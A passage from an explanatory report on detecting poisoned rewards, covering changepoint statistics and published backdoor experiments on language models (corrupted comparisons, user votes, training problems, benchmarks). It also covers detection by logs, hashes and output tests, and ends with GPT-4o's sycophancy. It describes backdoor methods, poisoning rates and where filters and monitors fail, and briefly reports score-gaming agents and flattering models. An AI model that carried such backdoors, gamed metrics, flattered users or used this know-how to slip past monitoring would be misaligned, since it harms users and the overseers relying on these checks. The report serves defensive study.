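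The test compares an article's rewards with its own earlier rewards, so it needs earlier rewards that have not been tampered with. If an attacker deletes a quarter of A's successes from the first showing onwards, A's average settles near 0.45 and stays there. All the intervals overlap around 0.45, as they would for an article that 45% of readers really finished. Even after a million showings, the chance of an alarm is no higher than the false-alarm rate.

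A short honest period helps little, because the intervals from the first few showings are so wide that they exclude almost nothing. With the settings above, and again ignoring chance, A needs about 370 honest showings before a permanent drop from 0.6 to 0.45 would ever empty the overlap. *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (2025) gives a similar condition for a broad class of tests. Its guarantee of an alarm holds only if the number of observations before the change, multiplied by the strength of the signal in each one, exceeds a certain level.

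Operators often train a new bandit on old records so that it doesn't have to learn from scratch. *Beyond Reward Suppression* studies attackers who alter those records before the live service starts. A test that uses the stored rewards as its baseline will then classify the altered rewards as normal.

### The fastest possible alarm

The homogeneity test is only one method, and a better one might be quicker. Statisticians have worked out how quick any method could be. The answer depends on how different the rewards look before and after the change, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If f₀ is the distribution of a reward before the change and f₁ the distribution after it, the divergence is

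D(f₁‖f₀) = the average of ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ) when x comes from f₁.

The ratio compares how probable an observation is after the change with how probable it was before. Its logarithm measures how much evidence the observation gives for a change, in nats if the logarithm is natural. D is therefore the average evidence per observation once the change has happened. D is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

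A detector that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms but takes longer. If an operator can accept one false alarm every γ observations on average (this γ has nothing to do with the discount), then Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the smallest possible average delay as roughly

ln(γ) / D(f₁‖f₀).

This result is asymptotic, meaning it becomes accurate as false alarms become rare. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the field, Gary Lorden proved it in 1971 for independent observations, and later work extended it to some kinds of dependent data.

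Consider an article with a click rate of 5.0% that an attacker raises to 5.5%. After the change, a click is 1.1 times as probable as before and provides ln(1.1) = 0.0953 nats of evidence. A visit without a click provides ln(0.945/0.95) = −0.0053 nats. The average is

0.055 × 0.0953 − 0.945 × 0.0053 = 0.000255 nats per observation.

For one false alarm per million observations, the detector has to accumulate ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats. Dividing 13.8 by 0.000255 gives a delay of about 54,000 observations. The table applies the same calculation to other changes. Its last column shows how many extra clicks the article would receive, on average, before the alarm.

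| Click rate moves from 5.0% to | Evidence per observation (nats) | Observations before the alarm | Extra clicks by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0% | 0.0207 | 670 | 33 |
| 6.0% | 0.00099 | 13,900 | 140 |
| 5.5% | 0.000255 | 54,000 | 270 |
| 5.25% | 0.000065 | 213,000 | 530 |

Halving a small change roughly quadruples the delay, because the divergence depends on the square of the change. Reducing false alarms adds much less delay. Allowing one false alarm per billion observations instead of one per million lengthens the delay for the 5.5% case from 54,000 to about 81,000 observations.

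How long these delays last depends on the site's traffic. A site that shows the article a million times a day could detect the move to 5.5% in about 80 minutes, although one false alarm per million observations would then mean one a day. A site that shows it 1,000 times a day would need 54 days to detect the same change and seven months to detect the move to 5.25%, and few news articles last that long.

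A simple procedure called CUSUM (cumulative sum) asymptotically achieves the minimum delay. It keeps a running score, adds the evidence from each observation, and resets the score to zero whenever it would become negative. In the 5.5% example, each click adds 0.0953 and each visit without a click subtracts 0.0053. Before the change, the score drifts downwards and stays near zero. After the change, it climbs by 0.000255 per visit on average, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 13.8.

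Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with simulated data whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, a change too small to see on a graph. CUSUM detected the change 60 observations later with an alarm level of 2, but would have raised a false alarm at observation 112 with a level of 1.

This form of CUSUM requires the distributions before and after the change to be known. The drop in A's finishing rate from 0.6 to 0.45 gives 0.046 nats per observation, so a detector given both rates could raise an alarm after about 300 observations, while the homogeneity test took almost 7,000. The comparison is rough because the two methods have different false-alarm guarantees. But much of the gap comes from the homogeneity test's reliance on A's overall average, which changes slowly because it includes 10,000 old rewards. Not knowing the later rate is a smaller problem.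 *Beyond boundaries* describes versions of CUSUM that estimate it from the data and, for many common distributions, achieve the same delay to a first approximation.

Detecting a change from clicks is slow because each click carries little information. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same bound to detecting when a language model's text becomes false, using 33 measurements on each token (a word or part of a word). It estimates the divergence at 3.5 nats per token. At that rate, enough evidence for an alarm at one false alarm per million would accumulate in about four tokens. Recording more about each visit may therefore help an operator more than waiting longer, provided that the attack affects the additional measurements.

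### Rewards that drift without an attacker

All these calculations assume that the distribution of honest rewards stays the same, but in a live service it changes. A news story becomes stale, different people read at weekends, and a new page layout changes what readers notice. The learner also causes drift. If it learns that sports fans like article A and starts showing A mainly to them, A's click rate rises even though no reader's tastes have changed. In reinforcement learning for language models, the average reward is supposed to rise during training. A test of homogeneity would raise an alarm in all these cases if the change was large enough.

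*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that most studies of attacks on bandits assume that each option's reward distribution stays fixed. A few allow it to change but limit the total change.

Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, model normal behaviour more realistically by replacing the single distribution f₀ with a set of permitted distributions. An operator might need such a set if, for example, sensors drift. The detector must keep false alarms rare for every distribution in the set. The smallest possible delay is then ln(γ) divided by the divergence between the corrupted distribution and the closest permitted one. They also construct a detector that achieves this delay when the rewards are bounded and "normal" means an average no higher than some limit.

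If the operator of the news service treats any click rate up to 5.25% as normal, a test must distinguish 5.5% from 5.25% instead of from 5.0%. The evidence falls to 0.000062 nats per observation, and the delay rises from 54,000 observations to about 223,000. If honest rates sometimes reach 5.5%, the corrupted distribution is also permitted and the divergence is zero. A test that looks only at these rewards then can't detect the attack without exceeding its limit on false alarms. This analysis is still optimistic, because Ram and Ramdas assume that the honest distribution, though unknown, stays the same until the attack begins. In a live service, it varies within the permitted range.

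A trusted baseline is a set of rewards that the operator has good reason to believe nobody altered. It can help by supplying the clean earlier data that the homogeneity test lacks when corruption begins with the first observation. If clean records from last month show that 60% of readers finish an article, a rate of 45% in this month's records will stand out within a few hundred showings. But an old baseline can't rule out drift, since the true rate may have changed since last month, and an article published this morning has no baseline.

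A baseline collected at the same time works better against drift. Suppose the operator sends a random half of the visits through a separate, protected system that records and scores clicks independently. A busy weekend affects both halves equally, so the operator can look for a difference between them. Detecting a move from 5.0% to 5.5% in the unprotected half without knowing the current honest rate requires about 110,000 observations in each half under the same bound, roughly twice as many as when the honest rate is known and fixed. The split must be random, because if the protected half contained only subscribers, a change in their tastes would look like tampering.

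The protected half can reveal tampering only if it happens after the two paths separate. It would expose an intruder who deletes clicks from the ordinary log or edits the ordinary scoring code. Fake readers arrive before the split, so about half of them go down each path, both click rates rise together, and the story looks popular to the operator. A baseline made of clicks also shares any weakness of clicks as a measure of quality, so an operator who wants to know whether the rewards are right has to check a sample of them by other means. No baseline for the rewards can reveal a changed objective that leaves their distribution the same, because the divergence is then zero however many observations the operator collects.

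## What have experiments on language models and attacks on live services shown?

An attacker who wants a news site to favour article B has to change what most readers see, so the operator can find a change in the click rate. Attacks on language models can be narrower. Many plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input has a particular feature, called the trigger. On other inputs the model behaves much as it would have without the attack, so its average scores barely change.

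Researchers have planted unwanted behaviour in language models by corrupting human comparisons, user votes, training problems and benchmarks. They trained the models themselves, and most had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

### Corrupted human comparisons

Later researchers usually compare their work with Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). The attacker in that paper is one of the people who compare answers for RLHF, and can write requests and say which of two answers is less harmful, but can't write the answers or change the training code. The attacker wants a model that refuses harmful requests as usual but complies when the trigger is present. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by altering a public set of about 42,500 comparisons, then trained reward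 models and language models based on Llama 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

Accuracy here means the share of test comparisons in which the reward model gives the safer answer the higher score. With 0.5% of the training comparisons poisoned (212 of them), the 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on clean comparisons went from 73.1% to 74.5%. Its accuracy on comparisons with the trigger fell from 73.3% to 42.5%, which means it scored the more harmful answer higher more often than not. The larger reward model's accuracy with the trigger fell similarly, from 76.3% to 45.1%, while its clean accuracy slipped from 76.6% to 75.0%.

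The small changes in clean accuracy are about what chance would produce on a test of 2,200 comparisons, so an operator would have had no reason to reject either model. Even if one test request in a thousand had contained the trigger, the smaller model's overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.03 points. Counting suspicious labels would not have helped much either. The attacker added one bad label in every 200, but even the reward model trained on honest data disagreed with 27% of the test labels, partly because people often disagree about which answer is worse.

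A corrupted reward model does no harm until a language model learns from it, and passing a backdoor on to the language model took much more poisoning than corrupting the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained language models against the poisoned reward models with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm), then used a clean reward model to grade the answers to 224 requests, with and without the trigger. The backdoor generally reached the language models only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, ten times the share needed to corrupt the reward models. Poisoning 3% was enough if PPO made two passes through the data instead of one, or if the attacker poisoned requests on only one harmful subject, though in the second case the backdoor worked poorly on other subjects.

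The difference arises because the attacker can't grade answers once reinforcement learning begins. A harmful answer then earns a false reward only if the language model happens to produce it when the trigger is present. Poisoning more comparisons puts the trigger in more requests and makes the reward model favour the harmful answers more strongly. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the developer uses the same requests in both stages and doesn't check the labels. Using fresh requests for reinforcement learning would keep the attacker's requests out of that stage.

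The language models' average grade on requests without the trigger held steady as the poisoning increased, but the answers could change visibly without affecting that average. In Rando and Tramèr's sample answers, the models with 10% poisoning answer three harmful, trigger-free requests with only an ellipsis, while the unpoisoned models answer in words. An ellipsis is harmless, so it needn't lower the grade, but anyone reading the answers would notice it. The attack may not be the cause, because Rando and Tramèr warn that their training process sometimes produced broken text anyway.

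A secret word is of limited use for affecting other people, who are unlikely to type it. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of attacker control of 1% or 10% of the comparisons and planted a backdoor that responds to a class of naturally worded requests. The backdoor worked on wordings that had not appeared in training, so users could trigger it without knowing it existed.

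Most of their experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The comparisons still determine which responses training makes more likely, so corrupting them is still reward poisoning. With 1% of the data poisoned, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 71.7% of the targeted requests when they were reworded, and with 10% poisoned, it did so for 85.6%.

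The attack caused only some of those harmful answers. When Dutta and colleagues instead poisoned 1% of the data with a fixed secret word, the model still gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the targeted requests, although its poisoned examples had contained none of the natural wording. The 24-point difference between the two attacks is a fairer measure of what the natural wording added. With 10% of the data poisoned, the difference was 34 points.

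On normal requests, the model gave harmful answers 23.7% of the time with 1% poisoning and 28.1% with 10%. The rates were almost identical with the fixed secret word, so natural wording did not make the attack easier to notice by this measure. A safety test on normal requests might still have given some warning at 10%, since the rate rose by more than 4 points.

Natural wording is also harder to filter out of the training data. The secret word raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it, by 59%, compared with 2.7% for the natural wordings. Dutta and colleagues tried six existing defences on a smaller model with 10% poisoning. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 75.8% of requests in new wordings. The best defence cut this to 53.2%, and the other five left it above 70%.

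With PPO, 1% poisoning was enough for success rates of 57.3% and 65.5% on two other models. Rando and Tramèr needed 5%, but the experiments measured different things. Dutta and colleagues counted harmful answers to one class of request, while Rando and Tramèr looked for a fall in the average grade across harmful requests in general. Rando and Tramèr also needed less poison when they narrowed the subject. A developer therefore shouldn't treat 5% as a safe limit.

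### One user's votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what an ordinary user, without an annotator's access to training data, could do with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This attacker chooses the questions and the votes, but the model writes every answer. They simulated the attack on two open models with 7 billion parameters, mixing 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones. The main experiments used KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which trains a model on individual approvals and disapprovals.

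In multiple-choice tests, the attack raised the model's rate of choosing a false statement about an invented animal from 5% to 51% in one version and to 65% in another. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a short general-knowledge exam stayed about the same or rose slightly, which is unsurprising because a general exam contains no questions about an invented animal.

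The results were weaker for open questions, the kind people usually ask chatbots. The false statements about the animal and the news did not carry over to open-ended answers, even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 examples. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, false statements appeared in 16% of answers. The exception was insecure programming, where 60% of the model's programs contained the flaw the attacker wanted after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it contradict what it knows.

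The training method also mattered. Under DPO, the attack reached only about 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers. These figures are far lower than those under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable. Still, the DPO results show that the problem isn't confined to one method.

Hillel and colleagues also found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. If this holds more widely, having many honest users offers less protection than one might expect, because an attacker would need no more votes to poison a large service than a small one. But the clean examples came from a general collection of feedback, so they did little to contradict the attacker. Votes from honest users on the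 same questions might have weakened the attack.

Rando and Tramèr concluded the opposite, that the poisoned share of the data matters more. They found that two passes through data with 3% poisoning had less effect than one pass with 5%, even though the model saw more poisoned requests over the two passes. They didn't add clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed, so the two results don't directly conflict.

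### Backdoors with an honest verifier

All these attackers lie about which answers are good. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, instead studied an attacker who only supplies training problems, for example by publishing a dataset that developers download, and doesn't touch the verifier that marks the answers. They added 200 poisoned problems (about 2% of the total) to datasets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science and programming, and trained five open models with GRPO.

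Llama 3 8B gave harmful responses to 10.7% of harmful requests with the trigger after training on clean mathematics problems, and to 75.7% after training on the poisoned set. Across the five models and three subjects, the rate ranged from 10.7% to 25.8% without poisoning and from 60.5% to 76.3% with it.

The poisoned models were no worse at their tasks. Each scored within 1.4 points of its clean counterpart on the subject it was learning, and more scored above than below. Average reward during training did not differ significantly either.

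Safety scores on requests without the trigger fell, but mostly because of ordinary training. Llama 3 8B scored 27.6 before training, 22.6 after training on clean mathematics problems and 22.1 after training on the poisoned set, so the poison accounted for only half a point of the 5.5-point fall. An operator who noticed the fall and compared it with earlier clean runs would probably dismiss it as normal.

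The verifier worked as written throughout. It checks only whether a response solves the assigned problem, so harmful text doesn't reduce the reward. An investigator who reran the verifier on the logged responses would get the same rewards and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

Guo and colleagues also compared training methods on a model with 3 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, needed only about 50 poisoned examples to match the effect of 200 under reinforcement learning with a verifier. With 200 poisoned examples, supervised fine-tuning lowered the safety score on requests without the trigger from 33.6 to 25.5, a clearer sign of poisoning than the drop to 32.1 under reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the attack also succeeded more often on kinds of harmful task that the poisoned data had not covered (81.9%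 of the time, compared with 38.9% after supervised fine-tuning). Rando and Tramèr had similarly found that supervised fine-tuning alone did not produce a backdoor that worked on new requests.

RLHF was the hardest of the three methods to attack, which fits Rando and Tramèr's finding that corrupting the language model takes more poisoned data than corrupting the reward model. The attack on verifier-based training uses long passages of instructions as triggers, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes them easier to detect.

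### Benchmarks that reward poisoned data

An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset needs someone to use it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) study data that plants a backdoor and also raises a benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to adopt it. The attacker either creates the benchmark or offers training data for it. Wu, Hong and colleagues tested the attack on three tasks: answering exam-style questions from a test called MMLU, judging the sentiment of tweets, and answering harmless requests that over-cautious models tend to refuse. They poisoned 2% to 10% of the examples, depending on the task, and trained two models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 4 billion.

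In the simplest case, the training data are poisoned but the benchmark is not. With 5% of the data poisoned, the smaller model's MMLU score rose from 61.3% to 63.6%, while the backdoor worked on 95.8% of new questions containing the trigger. Wu and colleagues compare the model with its state before this training, so the gain may come from the other 95% of the examples rather than from the poison. A developer would see only that the data improved the model's score on a fair test.

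In other cases the attacker also poisons some of the test questions by making their official answers wrong, and the developer trains on these questions. Training on test questions is bad practice, but companies have faced accusations of it. If 5% of the questions are poisoned, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%, while a backdoored model can score 100%. The benchmark then favours the worse model, as the corrupted rewards did in Banihashem and colleagues' example.

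A developer might have another language model rewrite the test questions before training on them, then remove any that are still close to the originals. The backdoor still worked at least 90.3% of the time after both steps. Rewriting erased some kinds of trigger almost entirely but nearly always left others intact.

In the last case, the attacker controls separate training and test sets and puts the same hidden shortcut in both, which raises the test score. Only the training set contains the backdoor examples. The smaller model's MMLU score rose from 62.8% to 99.2%, a gain about 34 points larger than with the uncorrupted benchmark. This difference gives a rough idea of how much a corrupted metric can exaggerate an improvement. A jump to 99% by such a small model should make a careful developer suspicious.

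Scores rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, and the backdoor worked between 82.3% and 100% of the time. Wu and colleagues ran each combination once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. They also didn't test whether real developers would adopt the data. When they used an honest benchmark and replaced supervised fine-tuning with DPO, scores still rose, but the backdoor worked at most 30% of the time.

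Two standard filters also failed. One removes examples with unusual text, and the other removes examples that the trained model predicts poorly, but the poisoned examples were unexpectedly more ordinary and easier to predict than the clean ones. When the text filter was set to discard no more than 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned exam questions and none of the poisoned examples in the other two tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that removing the most ordinary or predictable examples instead might work better.

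A poisoned benchmark can also do harm without any training. Wu and colleagues describe work by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on coding agents that modify their own instructions and surrounding software to improve their scores. A poisoned benchmark led such agents to write vulnerable programs without any change to the underlying language model. This is metric poisoning alone, because the agents used the benchmark scores to guide changes to the system, not to train a model.

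### What each attack corrupts

The table sorts the experiments by the attacker's access and by whether the attack corrupts the reward, the metric or only the data.

| Experiment | Who the attacker is | What the attacker alters | What it corrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | An annotator | Comparisons of answers | The reward |
| Dutta and colleagues | An annotator | Comparisons of answers | The reward |
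| Hillel and colleagues | An ordinary user | Votes on answers | The reward |
| Guo and colleagues | A supplier of training problems | Training problems | Only the data |
| Wu and colleagues, honest benchmark | A supplier of training data | Training examples | Only the data |
| Wu and colleagues, poisoned test set | The benchmark's creator | Test questions and answers, which the developer trains on | The metric and the data |
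| Wu and colleagues, both sets poisoned | Someone who controls both sets | Training examples and test questions | The metric and the data |

None of these attackers edits the scoring code or submits a hostile reward function, as a customer of a hosted training service might. A check that only compares the scoring code with an approved version would therefore pass in every case, including the three in which the attacker corrupts the reward.

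### Attacks on live services

None of these studies reports a confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning the reward of a deployed language model. OpenAI's own training choices caused its trouble with GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings. Users deliberately corrupted Microsoft's Tay through what they typed, without changing a reward.

Google describes deliberate attacks on the feedback behind Gmail's spam filter. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) describes how clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons contributed to a reputation score for each sender. The filter immediately treated mail from senders with very low scores as spam. The clicks also supplied examples from which a learning program worked out new rules. In a later description, Google still says it relies on "machine learning powered by user feedback".

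Spammers have tried to exploit these buttons. Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research at the time, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced groups regularly report huge numbers of spam emails as not spam. He counts at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, including only those that Google noticed. He doesn't say how many false reports the groups sent, what share of all reports they made up, or whether any attempt let more spam through.

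Bursztein calls these attempts data poisoning because the false reports change the labels a classifier learns from. For the attacker, though, the reports work much like votes on a chatbot's answers, because anyone with an account can send them and the service learns from them.

The "Not Spam" button may be especially easy to exploit. Taylor and colleagues say that many users hardly ever look in their spam folder to report mistakes. Honest clicks are therefore scarce, so an attacker needs fewer false ones to outweigh them. A laboratory result suggests that a small amount of false data can be enough. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make another spam filter, SpamBayes, useless.

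Bursztein also describes how users of the web forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores. This attack on a public score is closer to metric poisoning, since the ratings affect which apps people choose.

To limit such attacks, Bursztein recommends that operators prevent any small group of users from supplying a large share of the training data. Before relying on a new filter, they should also run it alongside the old one on the same mail to see how much has changed. A limit on each user's contribution would hamper the attacker that Hillel and colleagues studied, who needed 200 poisoned examples. If a service counted at most ten votes per account, the attacker would need 20 accounts. But Taylor and colleagues reported in 2007 that spammers were already using programs to create thousands of accounts.

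## What can operational logs and quality metrics reveal?

Limiting each account's votes protects only one entry point, user feedback. An operator needs other signals to monitor the scoring code, the model file and the release tests, and each signal covers part of the route from a click to a changed model.

| Signal | Where it can show tampering |
|---|---|
| Events sent, compared with events received | Rewards on their way to the learner |
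| Each source's share of the results | Feedback from users and customers |
| Record of changes to scoring rules | Scoring code and its settings |
| Hashes of approved files | Scoring code, reward model, answer keys, benchmarks and trained model |
| Statistical tests on answers | Trained model and the software that runs it |
| Benchmark scores | Trained model, on the subjects the benchmarks cover |

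### Following rewards through the pipeline

Zhang and colleagues, who described the travel assistant that learned from fake star ratings, give another hypothetical example. A coding agent chooses between Python libraries based on how often code that uses them runs successfully. An attacker falsely reports failures for secure libraries and successes for a malicious one. The agent then recommends the malicious library to other users, even though the agent's software is working as designed.

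Their first suggestion is to compare the events that the clients sent with the events that the analytics service received. Suppose the clients' records show 10,000 successes and 200 failures for a secure library, while the service has 6,000 successes and 4,200 failures. Both totals are 10,200, so counting messages would not reveal the problem, but comparing the events one by one would show that 4,000 results changed on the way. The news service could similarly compare its recorded clicks with the article pages its server delivered. If half of A's clicks disappear before they reach the learner, the server will have delivered about twice as many pages from that slot as there are recorded clicks. Comparing sent and received events is useless if the attacker runs the clients, because the false reports then arrive exactly as the clients sent them.

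Logs may also expose an attacker who runs only a few clients. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for a single customer or access key that supplies, say, 90% of the negative outcomes for one tool. A large honest customer with an unusual set-up could produce the same pattern, so the operator would have to investigate each case. For user ratings, they suggest watching for a sudden rise in five-star ratings from one region, or for votes at fixed intervals, which usually come from a script. An attacker with many accounts and some patience can avoid all these patterns.

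Another of their checks is whether answers that a safety classifier flags as risky regularly get higher ratings than safe ones. If they do, somebody may be training the system to take risks. This check might have exposed the user in Hillel and colleagues' experiments who voted for insecure programs. It would probably have missed the votes for false statements about an invented animal, because such statements aren't unsafe.

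These checks don't cover a changed scoring rule, which alters the rewards after genuine events have arrived intact. For that, Zhang and colleagues recommend auditing the configuration change log for unauthorised edits. The people who can edit the scoring rules shouldn't be able to edit this log. Someone also has to read what each change does, because an intruder using an engineer's stolen password leaves an entry that looks authorised. Zhang and colleagues propose these checks without testing them, so their paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

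### What a matching hash proves

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, which Zhang and colleagues give as an example for checking model files, produces 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same string. An operator can record the hash of the reward code when a team approves it and compute it again before each training run. If the hashes match, the file has not changed since its approval. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the file.

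Checking the program's hash would catch an intruder who edits the news service's scoring program. The same check works equally well for a reward model's weights, an answer key or a set of benchmark questions, if the operator hashes each of them. But if the program reads the default reward for a missing click from a separate settings file, an edit to that file changes the rewards without changing the program's hash.

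A matching hash does not prove that the approved file was sound. The reward function that taught Composer to issue broken commands was the one Cursor intended to use, so its hash would have matched. A reward model trained on Rando and Tramèr's poisoned comparisons would also pass if the developer computed its hash only after training.

A matching file hash does not prove that the server is running the approved model unaltered, since an intruder may alter the model in memory or change the setting that determines which file the server loads. Zhang and colleagues recommend watching for unexpected programs attaching to the running model and checking that each model file came from a known and trusted build. The operator must also protect the reference hashes, since someone who can replace both a file and its recorded hash will pass the check.

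For a model that keeps learning, the hash should change with every update, which at MSN meant every few minutes. A matching hash can therefore confirm only that the servers are using the file that the training program produced. An operator with records as complete as the Decision Service's could also repeat the training on a separate machine and compare the results. A mismatch would suggest that someone had edited the model directly. But if the rewards in the log were corrupt, both machines would produce the same bad model and the hashes would agree.

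### Testing whether a model's answers have changed

An operator can also examine what the model writes. A language model usually picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities, so it may answer the same prompt differently each time, and one unfamiliar answer doesn't show that the model has changed. The operator can use a two-sample test to check whether today's answers and answers from a time when the operator trusted the model could have come from the same distribution.

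Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed such a test for customers who use a model through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers. They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the old and new sets is then

average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

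Suppose that, on average, two old answers match at 12 of 50 positions, two new answers also match at 12, and an old and a new answer match at 10. The distance between the two sets is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 4 or more, the tester concludes that the model has changed.

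The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across changes such as compressing the model's weights, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. It also detected further training more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the further training used computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A tester may therefore not need to guess which subject an attacker chose. When Gao and colleagues tried the test on 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

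Later tests need less data or pick up smaller changes. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical method, to text samples collected at different times, and reports that the test can also detect subtle prompt injections. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's probabilities instead of its text. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over several requests before comparing them.

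They tried this on 58 altered versions of each of five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their method scored 0.915 at telling changed models from unchanged ones, and Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Their method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. A year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the older test. But none of the methods detected LoRA well, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported the probabilities.

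*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text it returns. The researchers set the model's randomness to its minimum, so that it nearly always returns the most likely first token. On a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model returns sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model returns the same token every time. To find these prompts, the researchers send random inputs three times each and keep those that produce more than one reply. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most services. They tried the method on 131 services and report that it costs a thirtieth as much as comparable methods.

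None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues deliberately do not distinguish between a retrained model, a backdoor and different graphics chips. They monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months, and at six of the providers they found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year. Customers can't tell which of these were routine. Operators can compare an alarm with their own record of changes, and an alarm that matches no planned change deserves investigation.

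Output tests are most useful for detecting tampering that leaves the model file unchanged. In three incidents in 2025, users of Grok on the social network X received a model with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. According to the log-probability study, the company blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In such cases, the hash of the weights would still match, but the answers could differ from those of a trusted copy.

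Poisoned rewards are harder to detect by comparing a model's answers over time, because training is meant to change those answers. A comparison of this week's Composer with last week's would raise an alarm whether or not anyone had corrupted the rewards. An operator can avoid these false alarms by comparing the deployed model with a copy of the file that training produced, running on a separate machine. Any difference points to tampering after training. But if the rewards were corrupt during training, both copies will give the same bad answers, and the comparison won't detect the problem.

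A dishonest provider can also try to defeat the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that such a provider might recognise the test prompts and treat them differently, or mix answers from the genuine model with answers from a substitute. A single "x" sent every hour would be easy to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) says a test should be accurate, use few queries and resist such providers, and argues that each earlier method fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

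### Benchmark scores after an attack

Unlike a test for change, a benchmark measures whether answers are good. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, examined how much a backdoor affects benchmark scores. They built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger was present, some models complied with harmful requests, and others labelled harmful text as safe, adopted a hostile tone or disparaged a particular person. For each set-up, the researchers also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples. They poisoned the data, not the rewards, but an operator who relies on benchmarks would face the same difficulty either way.

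The backdoored models' average accuracy on four benchmarks was within about 2.5% of the clean models' average. On TruthfulQA, one of the four, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, scores changed by up to 10%. A 10-point change on one benchmark moves the average by only 2.5 points if the other three scores stay the same, so an operator should check each benchmark separately.

Backdoors that switched off refusals lowered the model's TruthfulQA score, while those that changed its tone or turned it against a person raised the score. An operator who looked only for falling scores would have mistaken the second group for improvements.

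Hughes and colleagues conclude that basic monitoring of this kind can serve as a defence. However, they compared poisoned models with clean models that differed only in the poison, and an operator who doubts the training data has no such clean model. The natural substitute is the previous release, which differs in many other ways. A shift in the TruthfulQA score would then be weak evidence of poisoning unless the operator knew how much the score usually changes between unpoisoned releases.

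Some of the models showed a more obvious symptom, complying with harmful requests even without the trigger. With the strongest refusal backdoors, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 23% of these requests and Gemma-3-12B with 45%, so a routine safety test might have stopped either release. Llama-3.3-70B would have passed the same test because it complied with none of the requests when the trigger was absent, although it complied with 40% when the trigger was present.

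### GPT-4o in April 2025

Several signals can look good while the objective is wrong, as they did when OpenAI released an unintentionally sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The model told users what they wanted to hear. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what each check found.

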